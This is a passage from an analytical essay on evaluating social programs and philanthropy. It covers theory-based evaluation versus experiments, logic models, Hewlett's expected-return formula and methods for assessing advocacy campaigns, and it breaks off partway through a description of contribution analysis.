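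Hardly any of the original plans met this standard. The zones described problems and set long-term goals well, but they seldom explained how they would get from the problems to the goals. Many set targets without saying what was supposed to achieve them. Judge and Bauld blame this partly on "hopelessly unrealistic" timetables, since ministers wanted "early wins" as well as lasting social change. But Connell and Kubisch had found the same gap in American initiatives, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

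Services to help smokers quit were the easiest to map. In North Staffordshire, nurses in general practices would support patients who wanted to give up. Medical research already predicted how many would succeed with a given level of help, so the main open questions were practical, such as how many practices would join and how many patients each would recruit.

A program in Luton called "capacity for health" was more typical. Its leaders believed that if people in poor areas took more part in community life, their health would improve. After talks with the evaluators, they could set out their assumptions, three lines of work and some early indicators. One indicator was whether neighbourhood and youth action groups existed in every target area. But such groups are an output, and all of them could exist without anyone's health improving. When Judge and Bauld wrote, the program still had no clear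 measures for its long-term goals.

The method therefore worked best where earlier research had already established the difficult link. In Luton it usefully exposed the gap but could not fill it. The zones also found it easier to write a theory for one project than for a whole zone, although the whole zone was what had made ordinary evaluation so hard. These findings do not show whether the zones improved anyone's health, and Judge and Bauld did not claim that they had. A year later, in another article from the evaluation, *Building Collaborative Capacity through 'Theories of Change'*, Sullivan, Barnes and Matka (2002) noted that there was still relatively little empirical material on how the approach worked in practice.

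### Can tracing steps replace an experiment?

Thomas Cook, a specialist in research design at Northwestern University, thought evaluators expected too much of theory-based evaluation. In *The false choice between theory‐based evaluation and experimentation*, Cook (2000) accepted that it was useful for planning programs and supplementing experiments, but rejected it as a substitute for them.

Weiss's example shows why. Suppose 100 young people take the training, and 60 of them attend, learn, apply for jobs and keep them. An evaluator who follows the 15 steps will see the theory hold in 60 cases. But if 54 out of 100 similar young people find work without the training, the program is responsible for only about six of the 60, and the evaluator can't learn this from the trainees' histories alone. The San Diego figure that Weiss quoted came from a comparison with a control group.

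Tracing can be enough to attribute an outcome to a program if only the program could have produced the evidence. If a firm hires only through the program, its new workers got their jobs there because of the program, though some might have found work elsewhere. Tracing is not enough for most social programs, because people also learn skills, find jobs and join local groups for other reasons.

In *Randomized Experiments in Education* (2002), Cook made the general case that experiments are the best guide to the counterfactual. Researchers who compared experiments with other methods had often found that they gave different estimates of effects. Cook also disputed the belief that experiments had been tried in American education and had failed. Most of the disappointing evaluations of the late 1960s and 1970s, which put many evaluators off experiments, had not used random assignment. He knew of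 only three randomized experiments from that period on educational questions that mattered for policy, and one had assigned just 12 children.

He also accepted that an experiment can measure a program's effect without showing how the program produced it. "No more black box experiments," he wrote, and he proposed measuring the intermediate steps inside the experiment. This is surely the best of the options for a job-training program, which can assign its places by lottery. It would have shown Weiss both the size of the gain and the step at which most trainees dropped out.

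Experiments are harder to apply to a whole neighbourhood. Connell and Kubisch had answered the experimentalists two years before Cook's chapter appeared. They argued that people should believe an initiative had worked if it had set out a plausible theory in advance and carried out its activities as planned, if the early, intermediate and long-term results had all reached the predicted size, and if no obvious outside change could explain them. They admitted that this would probably not satisfy the most skeptical researchers. But they thought experiments had become dominant partly because most social programs have small effects, which are hard to detect without a control group. Community initiatives aimed to transform neighbourhoods, and they thought a change that large could be detected with a less exact comparison.

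The argument is sound for large changes. If unemployment halves in one neighbourhood and stays the same in all the surrounding ones, few people will demand random assignment. But planners may hope for a large change and get a small one. The programs Weiss described had produced modest gains at best, and figures for a whole neighbourhood change slowly. Cook's objection applies in full to an initiative with a modest effect.

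Connell and Kubisch also claimed that agreeing on a theory in advance gives everyone involved a standard of evidence that they will find convincing. That may help them work together, but whether they are convinced is a weak test of truth, because the people who run and fund an initiative have the most reason to want to believe it works.

### The five-box model

Most American charities encountered these ideas in a simpler form. A 1993 law required federal agencies to set goals and report on their performance. Anderson recalls that funders of all kinds began to emphasize outcomes and accountability more in the early to mid-1990s. United Way of America, the national body for a network of local charity fundraisers, published a guide to measuring outcomes in 1996. The Kellogg Foundation followed with an evaluation handbook in 1998, which reached nearly 7,500 people, and then with the 2004 edition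 of its *Logic Model Development Guide*. The basic model in the 2004 guide is close to the one United Way promoted.

Users read the model's five boxes, from resources to impact, as a series of if–then statements, much like the steps of a logframe. Kellogg's staff expected short-term outcomes within one to three years, long-term outcomes within four to six, and impact within seven to ten, often after the funding had ended. They advised charities to fill in the results before the activities, under the motto "plan backward, implement forward".

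The guide's main example is a free clinic in a fictional place called Mytown, where uninsured people go to the hospital emergency room because they have no regular doctor. The finished model lists seven entries in its impact box, none of which measures whether anyone in Mytown is healthier. One is a 25% fall in emergency visits by uninsured people, and most of the others, such as 300 medical volunteers, an endowment and 900 patients a year, are signs that the clinic is thriving.

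Of Weiss's warnings, the guide best preserves the one about measurement. It criticises charities for reporting the number of training sessions they have held as if these were results, and it calls for every outcome to be specific, measurable and dated. It also acknowledges that a group may struggle to agree on one picture of a program. But it treats a single, fairly simple picture as the aim, whereas Weiss wanted evaluators to consider several routes by which a program might work.

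Her warning about loose theories is much harder to find in the exercises. The three checklists for building a model have 27 items in total. They cover whether the outcomes are realistic, the assumptions are clear and everyone agrees with the model, but not what finding would show that the theory was wrong.

The guide does ask how the clinic could rule out other reasons for a fall in emergency visits, such as uninsured people leaving town or local employers starting to offer insurance. It answers that community programs can seldom prove they caused a change, but that a well-made logic model can support a reasonable claim that they contributed to it. Proof may well be out of reach, but the logic model would look the same whichever explanation was true. The clinic could learn more by asking its patients where they used to go for treatment.

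Mytown's planners also make the mistake that Weiss described under interpretation. They expect the clinic to succeed because a similar one in "Anothertown" cut emergency visits by 25%, and they call the approach "proven" there. They give local reasons for confidence, such as Mytown's strong tradition of volunteering, but they have only one result from Anothertown and no information about what else was happening there.

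The exercise on why a program should work comes third in the guide, after the two that fill in the five boxes. Kellogg's staff put it there because it is slightly harder, although they say most new programs should start with it. A charity that stopped after the second exercise could send its funder a complete logic model without having written down why the program should work.

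## Foundations attach probabilities and costs to the chain, 2004 to 2012

A foundation could learn from logic models in Kellogg's format what each charity expected to achieve, but not how likely each one was to succeed or which would do the most good for the money. In the 2000s a few American foundations began to estimate both. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation in California tried this on some of the hardest cases, under Paul Brest, a former dean of Stanford Law School who was its president from 2000 to 2012.

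Brest called his approach strategic philanthropy. In *The Power of Theories of Change*, Brest (2010) writes that it requires funders and the organisations they support to have clear goals, strategies based on sound theories of change, and reliable ways to assess progress. He uses "theory of change" narrowly, to mean the empirical basis of a program, such as the belief that regular visits from nurses help first-time mothers become better parents. He calls an organisation's plan for applying that belief its strategy, or logic model.

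Much of this came from business. Brest writes in *The Outcomes Movement in Philanthropy and the Nonprofit Sector* that an influential 1997 article urged foundations to copy venture capitalists. A donor could use the approach equally well for malaria or for an orchestra, because it doesn't specify which goals to choose. In Brest's phrase, the heart selects the goal, and the head then works out how to achieve it.

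### The expected-return formula

In *Calculated Impact*, Brest, Harvey and Low (2009) give a formula for the benefit a funder can expect from each dollar:

expected return = (outcome × probability of the outcome × philanthropic contribution) ÷ cost

The outcome is the benefit if everything goes to plan and the funder is solely responsible for it. The probability is the chance that everything goes to plan. The philanthropic contribution is the funder's share of the credit, since other people usually pay for the work too. The cost is the grant plus the expense of administering it, minus any money the funder gets back.

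Their most ambitious example is a Hewlett plan to reduce corruption in Nigeria. The foundation wanted to know what about $30 million in grants could achieve over eight years. The money would pay for groups to monitor budgets and track government spending, and for training officials to carry out freedom of information laws. The theory of change was roughly this:

budget monitoring → less corruption → more effective government → higher incomes for the poor

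Hewlett's staff estimated the terms one at a time:

1. **Outcome.** Expert analyses and Hewlett's experience in Mexico suggested that the whole effort, including other funders' work, could double the incomes of about 8 million people living on less than $2 a day. Their average income was $644 a year. If the gain lasted ten years, each person would receive an extra $6,440.
2. **Probability.** After consulting outside experts, the staff put the chance of success at 25%, because so many parts of the plan had to work together.
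3. **Contribution.** Hewlett would provide less than 5% of the resources, but its staff thought its leadership would draw in others, so they claimed 10% of the credit.
4. **Cost.** Grants and administration came to $30 million.

8,000,000 × $6,440 × 0.25 × 0.10 ÷ $30,000,000 ≈ $43

On these figures, each dollar would raise the incomes of poor Nigerians by $43. A single figure, 25%, covers all the arrows in the chain together. The calculation also leaves out partial success, although incomes seem at least as likely to rise by a tenth as to double.

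The 10% share of the credit is even harder to justify. If Hewlett had claimed credit only in proportion to its money, the return would have been $21 or less, so its staff's opinion of the foundation's influence at least doubled the result. Assigning a share of the credit also doesn't show whether the other funders would have succeeded without Hewlett.

### Robin Hood and Acumen

*Calculated Impact* applies the same formula to two other funders:

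| | Robin Hood: job training | Acumen: bed nets | Hewlett: corruption in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | $9.2 million in income | 10 million person-years of malaria protection | $51.5 billion in income |
| Probability | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Contribution | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost | $200,000 | $65,000 | $30 million |
| Return per dollar | $23 | 30.8 person-years | $43 |

Robin Hood, which fights poverty in New York City, had the best data. Its example is Bob's Jobs, a fictional program based on real ones, which trains women for construction work. Of the 150 women who enrolled, 72 finished, and 31 of those still had jobs a year later, earning about $12,000 a year more than before. Robin Hood assumes that they will stay employed for 30 years, that their pay will rise 1.5% a year faster than inflation, and that their children will also earn more. It discounts future income by 3.5% a year.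 (Hewlett didn't discount its ten years of gains in Nigeria. At the same rate, its $43 would have been about $36.) Robin Hood uses a probability of 1.0 because the results already include the women who dropped out.

About nine-tenths of the $9.2 million comes from assuming that those 31 women keep their higher pay for 30 years. If the higher pay lasted only five years, the return would fall from $23 to about $7, even with the children's gain unchanged. Robin Hood compares each woman's pay only with what she earned before, so its estimate is open to Cook's objection that some trainees would have found better work anyway. The contribution of 0.5 doesn't correct for this, because it only divides the credit among the program's donors.

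Acumen Fund, which finances businesses that serve poor people in developing countries, compared each investment with a charitable use of the same money. It could lend $325,000 to a Tanzanian company that would make long-lasting bed nets, or give that sum to a charity that would hand out ordinary ones. Acumen counted years of protection rather than putting a dollar value on health. It calculated that the loan would be about 24 times as cost-effective as the grant, mainly because it expected to get its $325,000 back and so counted only $65,000 in administrative costs. If the company made the nets but never repaid the loan, the advantage would shrink to about four times. Acumen knew that either plan could fail, but for simplicity it set both probabilities of success at 1.0, which favours whichever plan is riskier.

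### Numbers for links that nobody had measured

Brest and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are far larger for Nigeria than for job training, with "deep uncertainties at almost every node". They argue that the estimate is still the funder's best guess, and that there is no reason in advance to think it too high or too low. That is doubtful, because people who design a program tend to be optimistic about it, and a funder who picks the highest of several rough estimates will often pick one that is too high.

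The Hewlett Foundation's *Doing good today and better tomorrow* (2009) describes how its environment program tried to make its guesses more systematic when planning conservation work in the North American West. For a policy such as stricter oil and gas standards in Utah, staff used maps to estimate how much land would benefit. They estimated the chance of winning a policy change from data on voters' preferences and expert opinion. Specialists filled in surveys on each strategy's benefit, cost and likelihood of success, and a second group with knowledge of the whole region then discussed and ranked the results. Finally, a computer program searched for the cheapest combination of strategies that would meet the conservation targets.

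The experts made at least one useful correction. They moved fuel standards down the list because these were already part of the national climate agenda, so Hewlett's money was less needed there. The formula has no separate term for this kind of counterfactual judgement.

Foundations now had a formula for combining doubtful assumptions, which the logframe's designers had lacked, and they could put a number on a link that nobody had measured. This made disagreements easier to settle, or at least to trace to a particular assumption. Someone who thought the chance of success in Nigeria was 10% could calculate a return of $17, and people could then argue about why one of them believed 10% and another 25%. Acumen's chief investment officer thought the exercise was valuable for this kind of thinking, not for the final number.

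But a guess looks the same as a measurement once it is in the formula. The $43 for Nigeria appears to beat the $23 for Bob's Jobs, although the first depends on expert opinion about a whole country and the second starts from employment records. Brest's 2015 essay *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* quotes a Robin Hood employee who found the power of such figures "very scary". Once people heard that a program had a seven-to-one ratio, they remembered it, however many papers explained what was wrong with the estimate.

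### Test, replicate, refine

In his 2010 article, Brest argues that funders have to rely on intuition when a field is young but should demand better evidence as it matures. He borrows three stages of evidence from the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which funds programs for young people. In the first stage, a program has a plausible theory and some success stories. In the second, it collects data rigorously and compares its participants with similar young people outside the program. In the third, it has statistically rigorous evidence of its impact, for example from a randomized trial.

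Brest's example is KIPP, a network of American charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) with long days and high expectations. It began in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 anecdotes of its success had persuaded two major donors to pay for new schools near San Francisco. A 2005 evaluation found that KIPP pupils there did much better than similar pupils in ordinary public schools. But parents who choose KIPP may differ from other parents in ways that also help their children. By 2008 Brest thought the program was ready for a randomized trial, whose results researchers expected to publish in 2014.

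If the trial found a large effect, new schools with similar pupils wouldn't need trials of their own. Evaluators could check that each school followed the KIPP method and that its pupils were making progress. Gasper had accepted the same argument for iodine supplements. Brest also wanted funders to publish what they learned, including their failures, so that a whole field could drop theories that didn't work. He cited a large study funded by Congress that strongly indicated that abstinence-only sex education did not prevent teenage pregnancy.

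This works for schools because, as Brest says, next year's pupils are much like this year's. He made an exception for advocacy groups, which need room to change their theories when politics changes. The Nigerian plan doesn't fit the three stages well either, because there is no sample of similar countries on which to run a trial. Testing could therefore do the least to correct Hewlett's formula in the cases where the formula was most speculative.

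### The critics and Brest's replies

Bruce Sievers, a former foundation director, had warned in 2004 that a focus on measurable outcomes could distort an organisation's work and crowd out more important aims. He pointed to the environmental and gay equality movements, which had changed American life with philanthropy's help, in ways that a return on investment could not measure. In a reply to Brest's 2015 essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he wrote that the expected-return approach reduces philanthropy to something like "a business deal or a controlled scientific experiment". He argued that social change has too many causes for anyone to predict it, that the people involved may disagree about what success is, and that a funder's power to define success doesn't make the definition right. He also argued that a donor who behaves like an owner undermines the equality that civil society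 depends on.

Brest thinks Sievers conflates providing services with pursuing large-scale social change. Metrics suit organisations that provide services, and strategic funders adapt them for social change. Even a moral movement can plan, and Brest's best example is the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, whose lawyers challenged segregation in graduate and professional schools before turning to the more contentious issue of children's schools. The example strongly supports having a theory of change, but it gives less support to the formula, because the lawyers didn't need to calculate a return to choose their cases.

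Brest later conceded part of the concern about distortion. In 2009 he and his co-authors had seen "no signs" of funders pursuing numbers single-mindedly. By 2015 he acknowledged that Hewlett had sometimes given its estimates too much weight, until program officers objected to figures that didn't match their experience. He concluded that funders should check judgement and numbers against each other. Sievers called this a "fudge factor", since a foundation that can overrule its numbers whenever it likes ends up deciding much as everyone else does. That seems right unless the foundation records when it overruled a number and later checks whether the number or its own judgement was closer.

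Other critics worried more about the burden on grantees, the organisations that receive the money. In his 2010 article, Brest quotes Susan Berresford, a former president of the Ford Foundation, on the "wearying and unnecessary demands" of funders' planning. He also quotes Sheela Patel, an Indian social entrepreneur, who complained that funders imposed logic models and expected "complete solutions" within two years. Darren Walker wrote that he and his colleagues at a community development group in Harlem had sometimes felt "imprisoned" by logic frameworks and theories of change.

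Brest accepts much of this. He says that funders should be patient, pay the full cost of the work and agree on measures with grantees, and that nobody should collect information they are unlikely to use. When a funder's and a grantee's goals are well aligned, he thinks the funder should normally give money for general running costs and let the grantee decide how to spend it. But he concedes that grantees who depend on small grants can rarely refuse a project that doesn't suit them, which means his remedies depend on funders' restraint.

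Some of the criticism came from inside Hewlett, where Kristi Kimball, a program officer, thought a funder should support many theories because backing one could stifle the rest. In *Letting Go*, Kimball and Kopell (2011) credited strategic philanthropy with making foundations clarify their goals, but said funders too often insisted on controlling how others solved social problems. Devon Kearney, in a later attack on Brest's article in Alliance magazine, advised funders to map every plausible theory and, as far as possible, fund them all. Brest had already replied to Kimball that no foundation can afford this, and that a promising idea needs enough money for a fair test. Different funders can back different theories, provided they share what they learn.

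Albert Ruesga (2011) argued in a conference talk, *Philanthropy's Albatross*, that making grantees write an explicit theory of change, beyond what their proposals usually contain, does little to improve grantmaking. A good proposal already explains what an organisation will do and why. Brest's case for theories of change is that funders often can't observe impact directly. It is hard to find out whether a youth club has improved its members' lives, for example, so funders have to judge whether its theory is plausible. Ruesga could accept this and still say that the proposal is enough. In 2015 Brest recommended five basic questions about an organisation's aims, strategy, capabilities and progress, which many proposals would answer anyway.

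Neither side had much evidence. Brest accepted that his critics could fairly ask whether strategic philanthropy does more good than giving out of passion or loyalty, but thought an experiment to find out would be difficult to design. He based his case on the belief that people are more likely to achieve a goal if they pursue it systematically.

### Why so few donors adopted it

In his 2015 essay, Brest also tried to explain why strategic philanthropy had not spread further. Many people give because a friend asked, or because giving feels good, and learning that a risky grant failed may spoil the feeling. Planning is also hard work. Foundations often hired consultants to write a strategy and then ignored it, or devised one to justify what they were already doing, the habit that backward mapping was meant to prevent. Brest still thought the main problem was that too few funders had taken up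 the approach. Hal Harvey, his co-author on *Calculated Impact*, later published an article titled *Why I regret pushing strategic philanthropy*.

By 2015 Brest was asking donors for an "expected return mindset", which was less demanding than the formula. It means weighing the possible benefit, the chance of success and the cost without necessarily calculating them. He said that some of the most important problems can't easily be quantified, and that a very large benefit can justify an expensive grant that will probably fail.

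The logic is sound, but the result depends on how small the chance of success is. A benefit worth $100 billion justifies a $50 million grant if the chance is 1%, but not if it is 0.01%, and few people can tell those two chances apart by intuition.

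## Evaluating advocacy and policy influence, 2001 to 2015

Many grants with a small chance of a very large benefit pay for advocacy, which aims to change a law, a regulation or a public budget. American foundations spent more on advocacy in the 2000s and wanted to know what the spending achieved. *A Guide to Measuring Advocacy and Policy* (Reisman, Gienapp and Stachowiak, 2007), written for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, describes early evaluations as "attempts, or even missteps". Some funders counted newspaper articles, while others expected a new law within the one to three years that a grant usually lasts.

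### Why a campaign is unlike a clinic

In *Risky Business*, Brest (2012) compares two imaginary grants. The first pays for a counselling program for teenage girls. In a trial with thousands of girls, 4% of those in the program become pregnant, compared with 7% of the others. The second pays an environmental group to lobby a public utilities commission, which regulates a state's power companies. The group wants the commission to require that a certain share of electricity come from water, wind or the sun.

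The trial gives a funder good grounds for predicting the counselling's effect on the next thousand girls. The commission, however, votes only once, and Brest likens predicting its decision to predicting whether one particular girl will become pregnant.

It is also hard to tell who caused a policy change, because so many people are involved. If the commission adopts the rule, the environmental group may have caused it, or another group, or a wind turbine manufacturer that gave money to politicians. Teles and Schmitt (2011) point out in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* that several groups will usually claim to have been the decisive force behind the same law.

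Unlike a job-training course, an advocacy campaign can have opponents who study it and learn how to defeat it. Public-interest lawsuits were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s, until their targets organised and found ways to fight back. Flooding Congress with phone calls was also effective at first, as a way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it.

A campaign could even end up further from its goal after reaching the first milestone in its logic model. A win in one state may alert the opposition, and a modest reform may let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem.

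Results may also take decades. Persuasion and lawsuits went on for years, mostly out of public view, before Congress voted in 2010 to repeal "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the American armed forces. A campaign also continues after a law passes. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which lasted, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which later Congresses gradually undid.

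Finally, advocacy may succeed by preventing a change. In 2006 Washington State banned discrimination based on sexual orientation, and Reisman and colleagues quote a state representative who expected that keeping the law would take "almost a constant campaign". If the campaign works, the law stays as it is, just as it would if nobody had threatened it. Stachowiak and Gutierrez later noted that evaluators had paid much less attention to this kind of defence than to new policies.

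### Judging the advocate

Teles, a political scientist, and Schmitt, who had worked for a foundation, compare two American campaigns to show how little one may learn from a campaign's result. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over many years. They worked out the policy in advance, brought possible opponents such as small businesses into talks, and set aside tens of millions for local organising. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions also worked for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a united group of environmental organisations and the backing of large companies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor.

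Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Two cases can't establish that, since the campaigns may have differed in skill or faced different opposition. But the comparison shows that money, allies and a worked-out plan are not enough. Teles and Schmitt think most campaigns end like the second one.

They conclude that funders should mostly stop evaluating campaigns and evaluate advocates. A good advocacy organisation can read changes in politics, understand its opponents and change tactics quickly, and a funder can look for these abilities over many years and issues. Teles and Schmitt recommend several ways to do so:

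- Read the organisation's work. They praise conservative foundations whose staff did this instead of demanding reports full of metrics.
- Find out whom other people in the field trust, and whom policymakers take seriously. Rivals may be too harsh and friends too kind, so the evaluator needs sources who will speak frankly.
- Look at how the organisation changed when its tactics stopped working.
- Count what it does for others. An organisation that trains young advocates and then loses them to more prominent groups may be doing its job well.

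They also advise funders to bet on many organisations and strategies at once, and to judge their grants as a whole over the longest possible period. Most of the money will then go to efforts that do not affect the final result. They regard this waste as unavoidable, because nobody knows beforehand which effort will matter.

They compare the ideal evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who combines unreliable sources into a judgement. If luck decides most campaigns, an advocate's record is weak evidence of skill, a problem the article doesn't resolve. Suppose an average advocate wins 10% of campaigns and an excellent one wins 20%. After ten campaigns each, the average advocate still has a 26% chance of having won at least two, and the excellent one has a 38% chance of having won fewer than two. Ten campaigns may take a whole career, so the funder has to rely heavily on how the advocate works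 and on the evaluator's ability to recognise good work.

Years later, in *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consulting firm Firetail, Teles compared political success to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but the outcome depends mostly on the spin. He said that people almost always read too much into political victories. He did not object to organisations measuring things to improve their own work, but he worried that the measurement would turn into an audit once a donor saw it.

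### What a funder can still estimate

Brest largely accepts this description of politics but thinks that funders can estimate more. *Risky Business* divides the problem by time.

Before the campaign, a funder can estimate its cost and how much good the new rule would do. The chance of success is much harder to estimate, and Brest warns that even experts lack reliable intuitions about unlikely events. The funder can still check for conditions that often help, such as a workable policy, a political opportunity, and supporters inside and outside the government. The funder then combines the benefit, chance of success, and cost in a version of the expected-return formula.

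During the campaign, the funder can find out whether the group's messages reached the undecided commissioners, or people who might influence them, and whether anyone acted on those messages. The findings may justify changing tactics or pulling back. The Hewlett Foundation concluded that its work on California's schools could not make significant gains until the state fixed deeper problems of government. It kept paying a few groups to do research and be ready if the situation improved.

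After the vote, the funder can rarely attribute the result to one group. Brest describes an exception in which the commissioners at first opposed the rule, nobody else campaigned for it, and the group persuaded them one at a time. Usually the funder can claim only that the group made success more likely, by an unknown amount. Brest also concedes that a win or a loss is weak evidence of whether the campaign's theory of change was sound. The designers of the logframe, however, had hoped that a project would test its own hypothesis.

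Consultants at Redstone Strategy Group, who worked with Hewlett, went further in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to predict and they get long practice at predicting them. Chess meets these conditions, and politics often doesn't. This is a serious objection to relying on trained judgement. The consultants' remedy is to score nine conditions from 1 to 5, grouped by the stage of policymaking they affect:

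| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Working institutions; an open policy window; a feasible solution |
| Adoption | A flexible plan; a strong campaign leader; an influential coalition; public support; powerful champions inside government |
| Implementation | An agency that is willing and able to carry out the policy |

They average the scores within each stage to estimate its likelihood, then multiply the likelihoods of the stages. Suppose the estimates for the electricity rule are 80%, 50% and 75%, which gives a 30% chance of success. If adoption would be only 20% likely without the campaign, the chance of success would fall to 12%, so the campaign contributes 18 percentage points.

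This improves on the calculation for Nigeria, where Hewlett's staff had assigned the foundation a share of the credit. The new method estimates what would happen without the campaign, but the estimate still comes from experts, whose intuition the consultants had just questioned. Averaging is also a problem. The consultants multiply the stages because strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another, but they average within the adoption stage, so a large public following can make up for having no champion on the commission.

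Staff at the Walton Family Foundation rejected the idea that advocacy needs special treatment. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Holley, Carr and Hightower King describe the foundation's grants to the New Teacher Project, which campaigns for better teaching. Its 2009 report, *The Widget Effect*, criticised how schools evaluated teachers, and the US education secretary soon cited it in a speech. The foundation later agreed on a logic model for another report, with media coverage and downloads as outcome measures.

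The speech is good evidence that the report reached a powerful person, but weaker evidence of influence, because politicians often cite research that supports what they already want to do. Downloads are even weaker evidence, and the interview with Firetail lists them among "vanity metrics". Holley and colleagues are right that these figures are easy to verify, but it is hard to find out whether anyone made a different decision because of the report.

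### Outcome mapping

Evaluators took one of their tools from foreign aid. Earl, Carden and Smutylo (2001) wrote *Outcome Mapping* as a manual for Canada's International Development Research Centre, which mostly supports research that other people have to use. They thought agencies were claiming credit for large changes that no single agency could control.

Their solution was to define an outcome as a change in the behaviour of the people and organisations that a program works with directly, its "boundary partners". In one example, a program installs water filters in villages. Evaluators would usually count the filters and test the water. Earl and colleagues would also find out whether the villagers responsible for the water can check it, change the filters and call in an expert when needed, because otherwise the water won't stay clean.

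The method has 12 steps in three stages. In the first stage, the program's staff and partners describe the future they hope to help bring about, name the boundary partners and decide what each would ideally do differently. They then write progress markers, a graded list of the changes in behaviour they expect to see, would like to see and would love to see. In the second stage, they keep journals on the partners' progress, their own strategy and how well their organisation is working. In the third, they choose a few questions for a fuller evaluation.

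The environmental group might treat the commission's technical staff as one of its boundary partners, with markers like these:

- **Expect to see:** the staff attend a briefing on wind power.
- **Like to see:** they ask the group for its cost data and check it.
- **Love to see:** they model a renewable standard without being asked.

The markers give the group something to watch in a year without a vote. Because they describe what other people do, they also guard against counting briefings as results. But the information comes largely from the group's own assessment, and a change in behaviour may have another cause. For example, the commission's staff might model the standard because the governor told them to. Earl and colleagues say that outcomes can be logically linked to a program without the program having directly caused them, and they present the method as a supplement to impact evaluations.

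Outcome mapping also seems to suit partners better than opponents. A power company may affect the vote more than anyone the group meets, but the group doesn't work with the company and would have no progress markers for it.

### Interim outcomes

Reisman and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for what changes before a policy does. Their guide has six categories of outcome. Applied to the electricity campaign, they might look like this:

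| Category | Possible sign |
|---|---|
| Shift in social norms | More residents think that power companies should pay for the pollution they cause |
| Stronger organisational capacity | The group hires someone who can read a utility's accounts |
| Stronger alliances | A farmers' association joins the campaign |
| Stronger base of support | More customers, journalists and officials back the rule |
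| Improved policies | The commission adopts and enforces the rule |
| Changes in impact | Power stations burn less coal and the air is cleaner |

A funder and an advocacy group can use the list of categories to agree on what a grant is meant to achieve. If a one-year grant pays for building an alliance, for example, it would be unreasonable to judge the grant by changes in air quality. The guide recommends starting with a theory of change and then choosing the categories, so that the group measures the steps it thinks matter.

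According to the Global Family Research Project's summary of *A Guide to Measuring Advocacy and Policy*, policies rarely improve unless some of the earlier categories change first. If so, a lack of early changes is much stronger evidence that a campaign will fail than their presence is that it will succeed. The campaign for the climate bill had allies, publicity and money, and would have scored well in most of the first four categories, but it still failed.

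### A grid of audiences

The list of outcomes doesn't specify whose support a campaign needs. Julia Coffman, an American evaluator, drew a grid for this in 2008, and Coffman and Beer (2015), in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, turned it into a planning tool. Across the bottom are three audiences: the public, influencers such as journalists and business leaders, and decision makers. Up the side are three degrees of change: awareness of a problem or solution, the will to do something about it, and action. For the electricity rule, the cells might contain the following:

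| | Public | Influencers | Decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Customers testify at the hearing | A business group formally asks for the rule | Three of the five commissioners vote for it |
| **Will** | Customers care enough to accept slightly higher bills | An editor thinks the rule is worth fighting for | A commissioner is ready to propose it |
| **Awareness** | Customers know how much of their power comes from coal | Business leaders know what wind power costs | Commissioners know that other states have such a rule |

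The group marks on the grid where each audience is now and where it needs to be. The group should be specific about who is in each audience, since an argument that appeals to trade unionists may not work on employers. Then it chooses tactics. If the commissioners already know about the rule but are afraid to support it, another briefing would waste money, and the group should look for a champion or organise customers. If the group can persuade the commissioners in private, it may not need to involve the public.

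The grid is quick to fill in and makes it hard to write "raise awareness" without saying whose awareness, or what should follow. But it has no arrows between cells, so a group still needs a theory of why one cell should affect another. For example, the group could move thousands of customers from awareness to action and find that the commissioners ignore them.

### Two theories for one campaign

*Pathways for Change* (Stachowiak, 2013), a brief by a co-author of the Casey guide, collects ten such theories from social science. Five are about particular tactics, such as media coverage or community organising. The other five are broad accounts of how policy changes, and Stachowiak suggests that advocates may do better working within one of these than several at once. Two of the broad accounts would lead to quite different campaigns for the electricity rule.

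The first theory, "large leaps" or punctuated equilibrium, comes from political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Government institutions usually protect the status quo and control how people define an issue, so policy stays much the same for long periods. It changes suddenly when people see the issue differently, new groups get involved, or the issue gets much more attention.

A campaign based on this theory would try to stop people from treating the rule as a technical question about electricity prices. It might present coal power as a cause of childhood asthma, recruit doctors and parents, and get journalists to cover the issue that way. It would probably ask for more than a rule, since the theory favours questioning the basic assumptions behind a policy. If the commission was hostile, the campaign could go to the state legislature or the courts. Early signs of progress would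 be new allies and news coverage that describes coal as a health problem.

The second theory, "policy windows", comes from John Kingdon. He described three streams that run separately: problems that officials recognise, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A proposal has a good chance of serious attention only when at least two streams meet, and its chances are best when all three do. These windows may open at predictable times, such as an election or a budget, or after a disaster.

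A campaign based on Kingdon's theory would prepare by writing a rule that the commission could legally adopt, checking the costs, getting to know the commissioners' staff and tracking when the commissioners' terms end. Then, if gas prices jumped, it would offer the rule as a solution to expensive electricity, even if it had spent years describing the rule as a solution to pollution. Its early signs of progress would be a finished draft and good relationships, and it might need no newspaper coverage.

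After two quiet years, the first campaign is in trouble, because nobody has started to see coal differently, but the second might be on schedule. An evaluator who counted newspaper articles would wrongly rate the second campaign a failure, and one who counted finished policy papers would wrongly rate the first a success.

The theories are better at guiding a campaign than at predicting its outcome. Stachowiak notes that the conditions for a large leap do not guarantee one, and campaigners waiting for a window can always say that it hasn't opened yet. This is Weiss's worry about theories too loose to test. A group could reduce the problem by writing down in advance what it would count as a window and what it would do within a month of one opening. If a window then opens and the group has no draft ready, its preparation failed, but if everything was ready and the commission still wouldn't listen,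 that is stronger evidence against the theory.

### Contribution analysis

Suppose the commission adopts the rule by three votes to two. None of these tools can establish whether the campaign was a cause. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, had proposed contribution analysis in 2001 for cases in which an experiment is impossible. In a later version it has six steps:

1. Set out the question of cause. Here it might be whether the campaign helped to change the vote of the third commissioner, who had been undecided.
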